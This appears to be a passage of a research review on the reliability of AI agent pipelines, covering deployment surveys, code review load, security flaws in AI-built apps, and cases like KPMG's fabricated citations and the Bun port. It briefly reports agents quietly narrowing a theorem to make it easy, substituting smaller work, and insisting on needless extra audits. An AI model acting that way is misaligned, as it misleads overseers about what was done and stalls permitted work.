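Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents. Sixteen of the teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent handles insurance claims by looking up coverage, then reviewing medical necessity, then identifying risks. It decides how to do each task but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in an isolated copy of the software, and its changes had to pass automatic checks before they reached the real system. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything.

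The teams said they restricted their agents mainly to keep them reliable, although speed also influenced the step limits. Teams that need dependable results therefore often avoid long, unreviewed pipelines. When a company reports that its agents work well, it may be describing five-step jobs that an employee checks at the end. Because these successes are a selected sample, they are weak evidence of how well an agent would research, build and publish a battery website on its own. They also don't prove that the longer pipeline would have failed, because most of these teams never deployed one.

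The 68% is a rough figure. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through university events, online communities and their own professional networks, and advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The builders also did their own counting of steps, which have no standard size. The survey dates from the second half of 2025, so teams may have loosened their limits since. Its sponsors include Amazon, Google and IBM, which sell AI services, and some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

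The same survey also collected opinions, which are weaker evidence than the step counts. Of the builders who had evaluated an alternative to their agent, 83% preferred the agent. But they had helped to build the systems they were judging, and only 39% of respondents had explicitly compared their agent with existing software or human work. When 29 respondents ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first, a category that covers reliability, speed and the ability to serve more users.

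### What people do when they intervene

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports that people intervened an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two, when the company Zafin used its own agent system to change two of its software products. Each request took an average of 7.8 cycles of work by the agents and staff together. The intervention count includes guidance as well as corrections, so, like OpenAI's, it can't show how many requests would have failed without help. Zafin also has an interest in making its system look good, although reporting how often people intervened doesn't obviously serve that interest.

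*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes in more detail how a research group that designs algorithms for computer chips intervened in its agents' work. In one project, the agents added restrictions that made a theorem easy to prove but abandoned the problem the researchers cared about. The researchers rejected the restrictions without supplying a proof of their own. Some agents in Lee and colleagues' experiment similarly replaced the required work with something smaller, but in this project the researchers noticed in time.

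The researchers also had to stop agents from checking too much. In four of the 16 interventions they selected from another project, they cut back reviews and procedures that were crowding out the research. Both the agents and their harnesses sometimes required another audit before continuing. A designer who adds checks because the existing ones are weak may therefore get a pipeline that spends its budget on reviews and procedures. The researchers chose which episodes to report, so this share is weak evidence about other projects.

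### Whether human review keeps up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

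| | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Part of that increase came from company-wide changes, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

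Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, their number rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show this.

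Reviewers did not seem to be more lenient with AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The number of changes explains the thinner review better than blind trust in AI does.

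*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues reporting that developers trust generated code too much, skip critical review, and rate the code as safer than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. This finding and the company's can both be true, because the ratings are opinions about code in general, while the company's records show what reviewers did with particular changes.

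### Errors that people notice

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose by two thirds. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests. Soon after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

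Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose that 10% of changes contain a serious error and people notice half of those errors. If the error rate rises to 15% but people notice only a third of the errors, they still notice errors in 5% of changes. A flat revert rate is therefore weak evidence of steady quality when people are reading less of the code.

At the usage levels of April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer at the company was 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug tracker.

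This company is also a favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and its engineers already knew the software they were working on. A person who orders a website from a single prompt usually has no reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

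The review rate was lowest for contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, a name that suggests people who run many agents at once. Other people reviewed less than 30% of these contributors' pull requests. However, the group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written pull requests were detectable in the study, so part of the gap predates the agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports worse results for open source, where most pull requests made by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Without AI, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny. The two studies cover different projects, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Neither measures how many faults got through.

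### More code and more finished products

If agents write more code than people can review, much of it may never reach a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

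The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for people to use. The "interactive" agents work alongside the developer, while the "autonomous" ones work on a task alone.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
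| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Adding across the rows gives the paper's headline results, an increase of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because only the first includes autonomous agents. Without them, commits rise by about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases. The increase in releases was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for the other two interactive agents.

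Developers may adopt a new tool just when they start a busy project, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of about 23%. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109% effect found for interactive agents.

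Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still perform, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. If those stages limit output, writing code faster has less and less effect on the number of finished products. Demirer says in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from his own business school, that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people take over because AI does them badly.

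The results show that the amount of code an agent produces is a poor guide to how many products it helps finish. But the gap does not measure how often agents fail. A developer may put five times as much code into one release because it has more features, or because the agent writes wordy code. Another may use the agent for experiments never meant for release.

The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's app store and the Chrome extension store also grew, though less sharply. Yet total use of the new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the three stores. Demirer and colleagues had to estimate use in Apple's store from the number of ratings. The share of new apps there with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

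Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly aren't reaching users. That seems right for total use, but the number of new apps finding an audience could still be growing even as the percentage falls. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise by a third.

Low use is also weak evidence of low quality. Demirer and colleagues say the extra apps may be poor, or people may have trouble finding them among so many others. An app that someone built for their own family could work perfectly and never get a rating. The stores also don't record which apps AI helped to write, so the connection to agents is inferred from timing.

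### Flaws in live apps

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined apps that were already online, whereas laboratory tests count security flaws in apps that nobody uses. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and leaving most or all of the programming to an AI system.

Deng and colleagues began with 74,800 public code collections that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from prompts. They dropped very small and very large projects and those with almost no documentation. They kept only those in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. This left 9,041 projects, including 984 web apps that anyone could open. The team drew 200 of these apps at random.

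Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, searched the code of every app and produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to trace how an attacker could exploit each one and sent harmless test requests to the live app. It passed 1,287 of them to two of the researchers, who reviewed them independently. The final count was 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per app on average, and 91% of the apps had at least one.

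One app, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not properly check who was allowed to see what. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities across the sample as high or critical in severity.

This is the best available scan, because the sample was random and the researchers checked more than a scanner's warnings. With 200 apps, the 91% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the result applies only to apps whose owners had published the code. Most businesses keep their code private, and their apps could be more or less secure. The 91% also doesn't show that AI writes less secure apps than people do, since human-written websites often have vulnerabilities too.

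A much larger scan, reported in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), found a much lower rate of security problems. The security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, about 5,000 of which (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. The two rates are compatible because Deng and colleagues looked for any exploitable flaw in the code, while Red Access looked for private information that was already exposed.

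The 1.3% is not a reliable estimate of how often such apps leak data. index.vn's *vibe coding crisis about 5000 ai generated apps expose data online*, a second-hand account, says Red Access searched Google and Bing for common terms on the services' own web domains. Such a search finds only pages the search engines have listed, and its results depend on the terms chosen. The same account says about 5,000 apps lacked proper access controls and nearly 2,000 of those leaked private data, which doesn't match Axios's description.

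Some individual cases are well supported. Axios confirmed several itself, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Some apps went offline within days, after the companies learned of the problem, which suggests the companies had not meant to publish the data. The services disputed the broader claims. Lovable and Base44 said Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose.

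Some of the services made new apps public unless the user changed a setting, so an app could show strangers a hospital's patient complaints even if its code had no faults and did everything the prompt requested. Someone who asked for an internal tool may not have said who should be able to open it, just as Huang and colleagues' incomplete briefs left out limits on access.

Both scans looked for security problems, and neither checked whether the apps gave users accurate information. Estimating how often unreviewed products contain factual errors would require drawing published products at random, as Deng and colleagues did, and comparing their claims with the sources. Complaints and corrections can't replace such a sample because they leave out products whose errors go unnoticed. For example, no customer of the battery site would complain about the missing sixth battery.

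## Case reports: published failures and published successes

A case report can show where one product went wrong if somebody has found out how the publisher made it, but it can't give an error rate. In the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026, outsiders know a lot about the products but little about how they were made.

### A consulting report with 45 citations

In October 2025, KPMG International, which coordinates the consulting and accounting firms that share the KPMG name, published a report on customer service and "agentic AI", meaning AI agents. One section described how organisations in different countries used AI, with 45 citations as evidence. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the citations accurately point to a real source. Another 28 probably refer to a real source but get its title, author or date wrong, and 12 are too vague to trace. (A hallucination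 is false content that a language model presents as real.)

The count of five is generous, because GPTZero's own notes list a wrong year or author for three of them. GPTZero also judged whether the traceable sources supported what KPMG had written. Combining its two lists gives this table:

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
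| Flawed but traceable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

An accurate citation therefore did not show that the claim was true, and 11 of the flawed citations led to a source that supported KPMG's claim. A program that checked only whether the cited pages existed would have passed two case studies that their sources did not support. GPTZero describes these judgments as selective, and some are debatable. For example, it marked one source down because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose it.

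Many of the errors are claims about AI agents whose sources don't mention any. KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund used agents to manage household appliances and car charging. The closest source is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which mentions neither. For a claim about agents at a Japanese railway, KPMG cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. In a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" are human employees. Like most of the unsupported numbers in the agent-written papers, these claims resemble something in a real document.

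GPTZero sells detection tools, so it gains from finding errors, and its detector's classification of the case studies as "likely AI-generated" is weak evidence. But the organisations in the case studies also disputed the claims. Business Today's *KPMG pulls AI report after companies flag made up case studies* (2026) reports that the bank UBS called the description of its AI use "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called theirs "not accurate", and Transport for London called theirs "misleading". The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings.

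GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for companies that use agentic AI, and that the tool reported examples whether or not they existed. GPTZero infers this from the pattern of errors and has no record of how the work was done. The errors could have come from an agent that searched and wrote in many steps, or from an employee who pasted answers from a chatbot. More than one tool or person may have been involved, since nine of the citations are formatted differently from the rest, and those nine include four of the five accurate citations.

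KPMG removed the report in June 2026, after it had been online for about eight months, and began an investigation. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already covered the report, and GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers. In The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, a spokesperson says the firm expects its people to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". Somebody following those guidelines would have caught the errors.

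### News sites with invented experts

Brown Brothers Media buys news and lifestyle sites that already have readers, such as Space Daily and the vegan magazine VegOut, and fills them with new articles. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Dupré and Christian (2026) counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the company's sites. Ziua News' *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), a Romanian reprint of their investigation, puts the staff at about a dozen, including the three founding brothers.

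The investigation found more than 50 invented authors. Space Daily credited articles to a "Dr. James Whitfield" of the European Space Agency, but the agency had no record of him. Another site published mental-health advice under the name of a Dublin psychologist. Trinity College Dublin doesn't offer the degree attributed to her, and the British Psychological Society, to which she supposedly belonged, had no member of that name. These checks are much stronger evidence than the results of the AI detectors the investigation also used.

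In February 2026, VegOut published a first-person story by another invented author, who claimed to have hidden tracking devices in plastic containers and followed them through the recycling system. A San Diego television station had done almost the same thing with four items in 2024. VegOut's list of items differed only slightly from the station's, and the article never mentioned the station. We don't know whether a person gave the model the original story to rewrite or the software found it on its own.

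By contrast, Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines* (2026) promises that "Human editors review, fact-check, and approve all content prior to publication". If the sites published 5,000 articles a month and all twelve employees did nothing but review them, each would have to check about 20 every working day, or one about every 24 minutes. That might be enough time to read an article but rarely enough to check its facts. The guidelines also say that every pen name represents a real person, but elsewhere the company says that a pen name may be just "an editorial device" for personal essays.

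When Dupré and Christian began asking questions, the company deleted large amounts of content. By the time of their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

This case is weak evidence about how often agents make mistakes. Former insiders said the company itself invented the authors, so the false credentials were a business decision. The pipeline may even have done what its owners wanted, since an article can attract visitors without being true, and the analytics service Similarweb estimated that the sites averaged 64.7 million visits a month.

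The Wire by Acutus, a smaller site with circumstantial links to OpenAI, accidentally exposed more of its process. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the site's public code revealed an internal dashboard with a field for background material and buttons to generate a draft and rerun the process. The site also published records of an automated review that scored each article on criteria such as quote accuracy. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* reports that a human carried out one of the five review steps and that the median time for the whole review was 44 seconds. That is too short to confirm a quotation with its speaker, so a claim of human review can mean little. We can't tell from the records how many of the articles were wrong.

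### Podcasts made for one listener

In December 2025, the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into an audio programme for each listener. The listener doesn't have to write a prompt. The software chooses stories based on the listener's reading history, and the listener can change the mix of topics or the computer-generated hosts, according to Michigan Public's *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?* (2025).

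The newspaper had already published the articles, so the software only had to retell the facts in them. In Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, the computer scientist Parsa Hejabi describes how such systems usually work. They extract the main information from an article, rank it by importance, write a script with transitions and explanations, and generate the voices. They can lose information during extraction, overemphasise one side during ranking, and invent connecting details in the script. The Post's system may differ from this general description.

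Within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch, staff had found mispronunciations, misattributed and invented quotes, and a source's opinion presented as the newspaper's own position, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. The Post's managers had reason to expect such errors. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reported that more than two thirds of the scripts in internal tests had failed to meet the newspaper's standards. ComplexDiscovery's *From Innovation to Liability* puts the failure rate at 68% to 84% over three rounds of tests.

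Those percentages overstate the share of scripts with serious errors. The testers could only pass or fail a script and were told to fail it when in doubt, because the aim was to collect as many problems as possible. Even if half of the failed scripts were acceptable, at least a third of all scripts would still be unacceptable.

The check before launch therefore worked, and the failure was the decision to publish. In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, a Post spokesperson defended the release by saying that the product was still a beta (a public trial version). It was still available in June 2026, when Digiday's *AI podcast experiments march on with Forbes’ new daily audio briefing* compared it with a newer product from the business magazine Forbes. We can't judge how accurate the podcasts are now from the tests or the early complaints.

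Forbes makes one five-minute programme a day from three stories, and says a person checks it before it goes out. A person can check it because every listener hears the same programme. If the Post makes a different programme for each listener, its staff can check samples and improve the software, but they can't realistically approve every episode.

### One person with a chatbot

Many published AI errors don't involve a pipeline. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of cases in which news organisations' use of AI went wrong. It includes writers who used ChatGPT against their employer's rules, articles by fake freelancers, and a New York Times story that presented an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation.

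*Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (Dupré) describes a failure at a technology news site. In February 2026, the reporter Benj Edwards tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from a source. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and during that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of the source's words, which he published as quotations. Edwards said that he was ill with a fever at the time and that he and his colleague had written the article themselves. The person he misquoted noticed the error, and Ars Technica retracted the article and later dismissed Edwards.

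Edwards's account shows where the mistake happened more precisely than anything known about KPMG's mistake. It also shows that a person can introduce an error when moving text between tools. An automated pipeline might have avoided this error by copying the source directly.

The largest collection of AI errors comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and academic, keeps a database of legal cases from 2023 onward that involve misuse of AI, such as citing court decisions that don't exist. According to The Irish Times, it listed fewer than 700 cases in December 2025 and more than 1,500 in June 2026.

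The number of known cases therefore more than doubled in about six months, but the rate of errors may not have risen. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, and that number may have grown as fast or faster. Courts may also be looking harder for false citations, and cases can enter the database long after the filing. Charlotin says the total is "not so high in the overall scheme of things".

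Courts are also better than most readers at finding this kind of error. The opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every decision that a filing cites, and the judge can punish whoever invented one. In a dispute over an Oregon winery, the penalties came to $110,000. A reader of the KPMG report had no such reason to check, so errors in reports probably go unnoticed more often. The database covers many people who used a chatbot for one document, so its growth is poor evidence about agent pipelines.

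### A software port

The clearest published success is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. A port rewrites a program for a different language or system without changing its behaviour. Sumner's port, from July 2026, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, while one engineer supervised the AI's work.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully. Most of the checking had to be automatic, and a port is unusually well suited to that because the existing program already defines the correct behaviour, including details nobody would think to put in a prompt. Bun also had many tests, which are themselves programs for Bun to run, so the same tests work on both the old version and the new one. As long as the agents aren't allowed to change the tests, they can't pass by making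 them easier.

A program can pass all its tests and still fail in situations that no test covers, such as an unusual computer or a rare combination of settings. Users would find such faults only after the release. The port is also weak evidence about short prompts, because the instruction "rewrite Bun in another language" comes with a specification hundreds of thousands of lines long, and the engineer in charge knew the program well. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025, so it has an interest in the port looking good.

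### 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The program rejects invalid arguments, including persuasive ones that might get past a tired reader or an LLM judge.

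OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts are not all confirmed successes. Mathematicians will have to check the rest by reading them, which can take months for a single difficult paper. The total also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. The agents in the chip-design project, which made a theorem easy by adding restrictions, could have produced a valid Lean proof of the wrong theorem. Reading one statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole argument, though. A person also has to judge whether the result is new or interesting, which Lean can't check.

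### Comparing the cases

The port and the Lean-checked manuscripts both had an exact definition of a correct result and a program that could test the product against it without relying on the model's opinion. KPMG and Brown Brothers Media apparently had neither. The Post is a partial exception, because its published articles defined what a podcast could truthfully say. But no exact rule separates a fair summary from a misleading one, so the Post needed people to judge the scripts, and it released the product despite their verdict.

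This fits the controlled experiments, where a program that had the correct figures removed most of the planted errors by checking the work between stages. A handful of chosen cases can suggest, but can't prove, that precise specifications and mechanical checks explain why some projects succeeded and others failed. The successes also came from AI companies or people close to them, with expert staff and probably generous budgets. They are more recent than the KPMG report and the Post's launch, so they probably used better models. Programming and mathematics may also suit language models more than journalism does.

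The two groups of cases also become public in different ways, since companies announce their successes while journalists and detection firms look for failures. A company would probably never have announced a port that failed its tests for 11 days, and GPTZero would have had nothing to investigate in an accurate consulting report that AI wrote from a single prompt. We therefore know little about projects that had good checks and failed anyway, or had none and turned out well.

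Moving an accurate battery website to new software would resemble the Bun port, because a program could compare every price, link and sorting order on the old and new pages. Researching the site from a one-sentence prompt is closer to what KPMG attempted. A program could compare each price with the seller's page, but without an existing site to compare against, it couldn't check whether the right five batteries were on the list.
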